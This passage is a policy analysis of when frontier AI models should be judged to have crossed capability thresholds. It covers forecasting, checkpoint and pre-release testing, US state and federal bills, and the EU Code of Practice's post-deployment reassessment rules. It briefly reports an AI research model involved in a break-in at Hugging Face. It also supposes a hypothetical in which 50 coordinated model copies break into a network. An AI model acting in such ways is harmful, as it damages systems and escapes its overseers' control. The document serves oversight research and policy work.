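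One objection is that tests of an unfinished model underestimate what the finished one can do. Developers adjust the weights in fairly large steps for most of pre-training and in smaller steps near the end, which often brings a quick improvement. A checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks that improvement. The developer can partly correct for this by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint with small steps and testing the result. Reinforcement learning creates a bigger problem because it can add abilities after pre-training. Earlier models give some idea of the likely gain, but a new training method may bring a larger one.

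The objection weakens negative findings much more than positive ones. If a checkpoint can already do what the threshold describes, the developer has good reason to treat the model as having crossed it and to act at once. If the checkpoint can't, the finished model still might, so the developer has to keep testing.

### Forecasting from smaller models

A developer can make a forecast before the run begins. It trains a series of small models in the way it plans to train the large one, measures them and fits a curve to the results. This works best for loss, a measure of a model's average error when predicting the next piece of text. A common form of the curve is:

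L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here L is loss and C is training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, while a and b determine how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it shrinks as compute increases. The developer estimates all three constants from the small models, then enters the planned run's compute to predict its loss.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early success in predicting a model's performance. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered these predictions before training finished. The HumanEval predictions were close for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did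 worse than expected on the easiest problems.

OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of that exercise. This is a serious limitation for forecasting capability thresholds, because they usually concern very hard tasks. If the small models never succeed at a task, the developer has no trend to extrapolate to the larger model.

A trend can also reverse. The same report mentions a test of whether a model judges a past gamble by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models did worse on this test as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well, so a forecast based on the earlier models would have been wrong even about the direction of change.

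Researchers debated whether such surprises were unavoidable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test requires a five-digit answer and gives no credit for a partly correct one. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.5^5). At 90% per digit, it succeeds 59% of the time, so the score jumps even if the underlying skill improves steadily.

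This gave forecasters some hope, because they could measure steady improvement in the parts of a task. But many dangerous tasks do succeed or fail as a whole. A plan with twenty steps can go from almost always failing to usually succeeding after a modest improvement in each step. Forecasters also have to know beforehand which steps to measure.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not made forecasts for single tasks dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the scaling pattern.

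Forecasts of the best score at a given date have done better. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well six methods would have predicted known results from 38 models. They then used release dates to predict models' ratings in a public contest between chatbots, and those ratings to predict scores on tests of AI agents, which are models that work through tasks using tools. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the software problems in a test called SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. An error of about six points is fairly small for a forecast made most of a year ahead, but the forecasters did not have to predict which model would get the score.

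METR tracks a broader measure called the time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each of many tasks, mostly in software, would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person five hours.

A forecast of this measure can quickly seem out of date, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, when the highest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative.

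Other forecasters have expected too much progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Progress that year was faster than the historical average, but there were none of the very large jumps needed to reach that level.

### Why a trend cannot date one model's crossing

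METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is close to Cotra's median forecast from January, but the change of tasks makes it hard to judge whether the forecast was right.

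Suppose a company set a threshold at a time horizon of 100 hours. Starting from the best public model's 27 hours, reaching it would take about 1.9 doublings, because log₂(100/27) ≈ 1.9. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about seven months. But the pace has changed before, with Greenblatt putting the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. If it returned to 210 days, reaching the threshold would take about 13 months.

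Even if the pace stayed the same, this date would apply only to the best public model from any company. A small, cheap model might never get near 100 hours, and an unusually good one might pass it months ahead of the trend. A developer may also have an internal model already past the threshold while every public model is below it.

Testing a model can also leave its capabilities uncertain. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 13 months of progress at the current pace. Cotra explains that the range is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to complete them.

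The trend may also be a poor guide to abilities outside software. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, and computers can easily check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A trend in software tasks is therefore weak evidence about when a model will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. It is more useful for deciding when to begin testing and how soon safeguards need to be ready.

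### Compute becomes a worse guide as efficiency improves

A determination based on compute avoids most of this uncertainty, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

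Those figures are for running models, and training costs need not fall at the same rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued for two years, a developer could match an older 10^25 FLOP model with about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold.

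This is a good argument against relying on compute alone, especially when the threshold is a number that legislators rarely update. It is a weaker argument against deciding early, because a developer using a more efficient method can still test checkpoints, and can include the method in the small models it uses for a forecast. Compute also remains a reasonable guide to which new models are likely to be among the most capable, as long as those models generally come from the biggest training runs.

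### False alarms

An early alarm can lead to unnecessary precautions for a model that turns out to be harmless, and this may happen often even with a fairly good forecast. Suppose developers plan 20 large models, two of which will cross a threshold. A forecasting method flags 90% of the models that will cross and 20% of those that won't. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two models that will cross and 3.6 of the 18 that won't, so two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

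Whether 3.6 false alarms are acceptable depends on what a developer has to do after an alarm. They are worth accepting to catch nearly all the dangerous models if the developer has to notify the regulator or schedule extra tests, but they are very expensive if it has to cancel the run. This suggests attaching light duties to a forecast and saving heavier ones for a checkpoint that shows real signs of the ability. Security is a difficult case because it is expensive but has to be in place before the weights exist, though the developer can use it again for the next model.

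### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders can check a compute figure on their own, but they need the developer's help to check a forecast or a checkpoint test. The EU AI Office also has few people to do these checks, though the Commission has proposed another 38 for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

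Companies have begun to address the problem with embedded evaluators, independent experts who work with a developer for an extended period and have nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced this kind of access for six METR staff, whom Anthropic compares to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

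OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR has already used its access at Anthropic to question a threshold determination. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, almost four months later, too late to serve as an early determination. But it shows that evaluators with enough access can challenge a company's judgement about models it is still using internally.

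The public can only partly check METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe which redactions mattered. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the disagreement.

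Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a further problem is that providers largely decide for themselves what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these choices. An evaluator with full access could still be checking the model against a standard the provider chose. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring providers to make them in a particular way.

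Governments are also considering a larger role. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. On 27 November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation, which the AI Office will hold in January 2027. The workshop's questions include who should qualify as an evaluator, when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should see models used only inside the company and receive advance notice of new training methods. The answers on access will matter most for early determinations, because evaluators who see a model only when it is ready for release cannot help decide whether the developer should have trained it.

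## The case for deciding just before release

Deciding whether a company should train a model is separate from deciding whether the public should get to use it. Most of the harm outsiders could do with a model becomes possible on the day they gain access to it. Supporters of deciding just before release therefore argue that if a law can require only one thorough determination, it should come then. American legislators have mostly agreed, and the EU's code of practice also calls for a full risk assessment before release.

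### Testing what people will use

The public will use the model's final weights, not a checkpoint from the middle of training, and will use them with safeguards in place. The safeguards are training to refuse harmful requests, filters on questions and answers, and rules about who gets access. Just before release, testers can examine the model without these safeguards to see what it can do, and with them to see how much of that a determined user could get it to do.

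OpenAI needed both kinds of evidence to release Astra with stronger protections after finding that it met the Critical threshold. Tests in July could not have supported that decision, because the protections were not finished.

Deciding just before release also saves effort, because developers train many models they never release. If a company trains ten large models in a year and releases three, it has to assess only three thoroughly. Deciding then should also lead to fewer false alarms, because the company can test the finished model instead of forecasting what it will do.

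A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release, unlike published weights, but by then customers have built products on it and competitors may have trained their own models on its answers. A government can also force a withdrawal. Rep. Lieu's office, announcing a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, says the US Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. But the office calls this use of the law awkward, and officials with a clear power to refuse release would not have needed to rely on it.

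### Release as a legal event

Release has a date and is publicly visible. The start of training is much less clear, because a developer may build a new model from an old one, merge several models or resume an abandoned run. If a product is on sale and the company's website has no safety report, a regulator can tell that something is missing without access to internal records.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of California's law, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore let outside experts test a model without triggering the duties that come with release. A launch restricted to a few paying customers would still count as deployment.

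Having a single decision point also gives developers some certainty. They can plan their tests around a launch date they would set anyway, and most already write a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has proposed rules under which companies would publish a system card when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability to an existing one.

### What the state laws require

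California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and share most of its wording. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

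None of the three sets a level of ability at which a company must hold a model back. Instead, the law, which uses compute to determine which companies it covers, requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that includes their own capability thresholds and how they will assess whether a model has reached them. When one of these companies deploys a model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

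The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish its findings at launch, leaving outsiders no time to object beforehand.

The laws differ a little on when a company comes under them:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does intended training count? | Yes, once training has started | Yes, once training has started | Unclear |
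| Does later fine-tuning count towards the compute total? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a substantially modified version need a new report? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who sets the schedule for summaries of internal-use risks? | The developer, if not every three months | The developer, with the state's agreement | The developer, with the state's agreement |

California covers anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same phrase. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a run that it plans to take past 10^26. That is later than in the EU, where a plan alone can trigger obligations. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, covers a person who "initiates the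 training of" a frontier model but omits the words about intention. Under that wording, a company partway through a run could argue that it has not yet used enough compute to be covered.

This matters less than it may seem because the most detailed duties begin at deployment. All three laws also define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so it is doubtful that an unfinished model below that total counts as one, whatever its developer intends.

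The state laws are clearer than the EU's about fine-tuning. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, even after release. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and later plans reinforcement learning that will take another 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The California and New York laws cover the company no later than the start of the extra run.

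The law is less clear about outsiders who modify a developer's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have made the outsider a frontier developer if the modified version met the definition, and freed the original developer from responsibility for that version. The enacted law contains neither provision.

All three laws require a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but each large developer decides how to judge whether a change is substantial and explains its method in its framework. A cautious company might publish a report for every round of reinforcement learning, while a less cautious one might publish one only when it gives the model a new name.

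The laws do impose a few requirements before release. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. But OpenAI released Astra about five weeks after first evaluating it, so both the first evaluation and the release could have happened between two summaries.

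New York and Illinois will also forbid large developers to develop a frontier model in the state, even without deploying it, unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company, its owners and its contacts, but does not cover what any model can do.

Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The audits and the duty to have a framework begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, including following its own framework, but does not have to retest the models.

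California considered a much earlier trigger in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to have safety and security protocols in place before they began training, according to a California Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 still allows for some movement toward earlier decisions. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that it will be covered, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". This provision concerns which companies are covered, which compute can settle early, and doesn't change when a model's abilities are assessed.

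### The federal bills

Three bills before Congress would go further by giving the government power to block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the clearest example of a release gate. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Roll Call reported that the administration's approach began with an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

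Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent verification organisations to assess models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticised the original July version for letting developers decide whether to release models that pose serious threats. That version also tied coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to the office of Rep. Obernolte, who co-led it, so a company could have known it was covered before planning any particular model.

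The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards. But most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would increase 32-fold in that period.

The bills also differ on who has the burden of proof. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, the developer needs permission, so doubt about a model can delay it. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues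 that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. With the tests that developers now have, the side with the burden of proof will often fail to meet it.

### How a developer reaches a decision

For now, the developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It usually starts by writing down how a model past the threshold could cause harm and what abilities that would require. It tests for those abilities with automated tests first, because they are cheap and take hours or days. If the model scores too high to rule out the danger, specialists question it with its safeguards removed, and the developer may run a small trial with people. Staff then compare the results with the threshold, senior managers decide, and the developer publishes its reasoning in the system card.

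Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). The trial measured the quality of written plans, not whether anyone could have carried them out.

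Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) already treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models at length, agreed with this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt seems well founded for this threshold in particular, because testers can't check a model's ideas for a novel weapon against existing expert knowledge, as they can for a known one, and nobody will build the weapon to test whether the idea works.

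Testers can fall back on comparing a new model with the last one. If the last model was well short of the threshold and the new one is somewhat better, the new one is probably short of it too. That is a decent argument while progress is gradual, but it fails when capabilities jump suddenly, which is the case testers most need to catch.

### A week of testing and eight months of study

The biggest weakness of deciding just before release is the shortage of time. In April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, a later OpenAI model. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers given only a week would have missed those capabilities unless they had faster methods.

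OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. This is a fair point about tests that a computer can run and score, but automation doesn't help much with a trial in which people have to learn laboratory work.

The same article also reports complaints from former OpenAI staff that the company had tested earlier checkpoints instead of the versions it released. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were basically identical to the final models. Even if that was true, part of the advantage of testing just before release rather than during training depends on the developer's word that nothing important changed.

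The window for Astra was longer, with about four weeks between OpenAI's first warning and the release. That was enough time to turn "cannot rule it out" into a definite finding, at least in cybersecurity, where it is clear whether a model has broken into a system.

Testing takes longer in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the kind of study that a determination about biological weapons would ideally rest on. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. Some were randomly given access to AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had the internet alone. The share who completed the core set of tasks did not differ significantly between the groups, at 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without.

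This is better evidence than a written test because it measures whether people can do the work. But it is not strong evidence that the models gave no help, because so few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

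By the time the results came out, about eight months after the trial began, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. The study would therefore have been no use for deciding whether the models people were then using had crossed a threshold. A larger study would have been more reliable but would probably have taken even longer.

Supporters of a release gate can answer that slow studies need not cover every model. A developer can occasionally run a large trial, give the same models its quick tests, and use the comparison to judge how much real help a high score on the next model's quick tests indicates. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that written tests may exaggerate how much a novice gains. But this approach depends on the relationship between test scores and real help staying fairly stable. A model that is much better at guiding a beginner through mistakes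 at the bench could change that relationship without scoring any higher on a written test.

A law could instead set a minimum testing period, though none of the three state laws does. Four weeks would allow serious work on hacking and rule out the shortest testing periods, at a modest cost to developers. Eight months would allow a laboratory trial, but any company that complied would be selling models well behind those of competitors elsewhere. Testing just before release can therefore measure some abilities fairly well and others only roughly, however honest the developer is.

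### Pressure to launch

Some people doubt that developers will be honest when a launch date is approaching. In 2024 the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet the launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

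Company policies give only limited protection against this pressure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment as one element that developers' policies share. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 got no credit for involving internal auditors. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let companies lower their standards together.

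The study judged written commitments, so a company with a vague policy may still behave well. The state laws give companies some reason to behave well, because they make it an offence for a company to break its own framework or make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a vague framework is hard to break, and the penalties are small. A first violation costs at most $1 million in New York or Illinois, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

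The stronger reply is to take the decision away from the developer, as MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act would. Another is to soften the consequences of finding that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI could admit that Astra was at the Critical level partly because doing so did not mean cancelling the product. A rule that banned every model above a threshold would give companies much more reason to find that theirs were below it.

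### Use before release

A check just before release doesn't cover a model its developer never releases, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups cited incidents like this one and asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

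One reply is to treat internal use as a separate release and require a second check before it begins. The SAFE AI Act draft does this most directly. The state laws do so partially, by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

Internal use lacks the clear date that makes release a convenient time to decide. A few researchers might try a checkpoint, then a team uses it to fix some code, and a month later half the company depends on it. The state laws do not define "extensively", so a developer can draw the line almost anywhere. The Hugging Face incident also happened during testing, which a gate for extensive internal use might not cover. The more of this kind of danger a law covers, the more it has to depend on company records and on-site inspectors, and the closer it comes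 to a determination during training.

### Tests that go stale

A test result can go out of date when the developer improves the model or customers find new ways to use it. The laws therefore require a new report for a substantially modified version. This requirement works reasonably well when the developer retrains the model and gives it a new name.

It works less well when the weights stay the same. Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027 with a careful report showing that the model is below the company's cybersecurity threshold. In March, a customer builds software that lets 50 copies of the model work together to break into a network, and the copies succeed at tasks that a single copy failed. The developer has not modified anything, so none of the three state laws clearly requires a new report.

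## The case for deciding again after deployment

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models can require a provider to redo its assessment after a customer's discovery, even if the provider has changed nothing. The reasoning is that a finding made at release applies to one version of the model, used with one set of tools and tested with the skill testers had at the time, and all of these can change within weeks.

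Providers usually keep changing a model after they release it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 15 September it had produced a new version, GPT-5-Codex. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes how OpenAI trained this version with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. In November, a later model in the series scored almost three times as high on the hacking exercise as GPT-5 had in August, so anyone still relying on the August score would have badly underestimated what OpenAI was selling.

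Customers connect a model to their own tools, often without telling the provider. Testers also get better at their work, just as researchers got more out of GPT-3 once they learned to prompt it to reason step by step.

The public also tries far more things than a laboratory can. Suppose one request in a million, phrased in some unusual way, gets dangerous help from a model. A team that makes 10,000 attempts before release has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen once. If users send 100 million requests a day, it will happen about 100 times a day.

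The Commission can use its new enforcement powers to correct a mistake made at release. After deployment, it can rely on evidence from real use instead of a forecast, which should reduce both false alarms and missed crossings.

### From notification to release

The fullest scheme for repeated determinations is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission released in July 2025. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out what providers of systemic-risk models should do from development until they retire the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025,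 but Meta declined.

A provider that signs must first write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce risks. The framework must define risk tiers, which amount to capability thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The scheme therefore includes a forecast, even though its most distinctive rules apply after release.

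The provider must confirm the framework, meaning that it gets the necessary internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In the earlier example, a provider that approved extra training on 1 March had to notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notified on that day, it would have until 12 April to confirm its framework, even if it planned to release the model in the autumn. A provider that notified the Commission three weeks before release would have only one week, because of the two-week rule.

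Throughout the model's life, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in the framework. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, inference compute or the tools available to the model. A provider might run a set of automated tests every three months, and again whenever it doubles the time the model can spend on a task. These tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation, so they take fewer resources. A worrying result should lead to a broader assessment or a full one.

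The provider must complete a full assessment before release, whatever the lighter tests found. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Four risks are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
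- harmful manipulation of people

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most of the evaluations involved. OpenAI spent about that long on Astra, but some testers had only a week with o3.

The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office. The provider must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A provider might write that its finding on cyberattacks assumes nobody can get many copies of the model to work together reliably. This list is the most useful part of the scheme because it makes the provider decide in advance what would change its mind. A provider that has named coordinated copies as a reason to reassess will find it harder to dismiss the 50 copies as unimportant.

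The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the day of release. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The Code therefore doesn't guarantee the Office time to object before release.

### Watching a model in use

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires the provider to monitor the model after release, gathering information about what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. The provider must consider methods such as collecting feedback from users, paying people to report flaws, analysing its logs in ways that protect privacy, and watching software repositories, online forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model, but it doesn't have to use them all. If it runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too.

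Outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Outside evaluation matters because a provider has little reason to look hard for evidence against its own product. The Code leaves the provider to set criteria for choosing these evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about how qualified and independent they should be.

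Serious incidents also inform the assessment, and the deadlines for reporting them are much shorter. A provider must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within 10 days for a death. Incidents and near misses involving a similar model can also be grounds for reassessment, even if another company made it. OpenAI's July incident could therefore have given Anthropic or Google reason to reassess their own comparable models.

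### Planned changes and outside discoveries

Measure 7.6 requires providers to update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. For example, one of the conditions they listed may have come true, or customers may have built the model into a new kind of product. Better test methods may suggest that the original assessment was wrong. Further training, new tools and extra inference compute can also be grounds for an update.

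The deadline depends on whether the provider made the change. If the provider deliberately changes a model, it must assess the change and finish updating the report before making the change available on the market. If the grounds for an update come from elsewhere, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. The distinction makes sense because a provider can postpone its own upgrade but not a discovery that someone else has already made.

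Some changes to a model after release are deliberate. For example, a provider might release a hosted model in January 2027 that scores 20% on a hacking exercise, below the 50% the provider had set as the threshold for its cybersecurity tier. The provider then wants to let the model run programs on a network and work ten times as long on each task, starting on Monday 3 May. If testing takes 20 business days, it has to begin by 5 April.

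Suppose the upgraded model scores 60%. The provider can drop the upgrade, offer it only to vetted customers, or add safeguards and assess it again. While it decides, the public has only the version that scored 20%. If the provider settles on adequate safeguards and confirms the updated report on Friday 30 April, it can launch on Monday and has until 7 May to send the report to the AI Office. The assessment comes before the launch, but the AI Office may not see it until afterwards.

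Now suppose that the provider leaves the model alone and the customer from the earlier example publishes the software that coordinates 50 copies:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | The customer publishes the software | Continue its usual monitoring |
| 15 March | The provider's staff find it | Consider whether the risk is still acceptable, and restrict the model if necessary |
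| 22 March | Staff reproduce the result | Begin a full assessment |
| About 20 April | Testing ends after 20 business days | Finish and confirm the updated report |
| Within five business days of confirmation | The AI Office receives the report | Continue monitoring, with any new safeguards in place |

Anyone who has heard of the software can try it for about six weeks, unless the provider acts before finishing its assessment. The flexible deadline applies only to the report. Under Measure 4.2, a provider that no longer considers the risk acceptable must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. A provider that reproduced the break-in on 22 March and changed nothing until late April would have trouble defending the delay. If someone had used the software in a serious attack on a real network, the provider would have five days to file its first incident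 report.

The two cases can overlap. If the provider builds the customer's software into its own product, that is a deliberate change, and the provider must assess the result before launch. The rule also gives a provider a small incentive to let customers build the riskiest additions, because it must assess its own additions in advance but can deal with customers' additions later.

A provider must also update the report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The rule on deliberate changes depends on the provider judging that a change is material, and a provider might make ten small improvements that each seem too minor to report but together make the model much more capable. The six-monthly update should capture their combined effect.

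A provider can skip the update in three cases: the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report; the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month; or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the provider has already assessed, on every risk the provider has identified. To qualify for the third exception, the model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no known features that would materially raise the risk.

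The exception for an unchanged model is the most doubtful. If the provider has not changed the weights and nobody has reported anything, it can conclude that the model has not changed and skip the update. But the provider would see the same evidence if the model had an ability nobody had discovered yet. A scheduled test with newer methods would be most valuable in that situation, but the provider may have no duty to run one except at the trigger points it chose itself.

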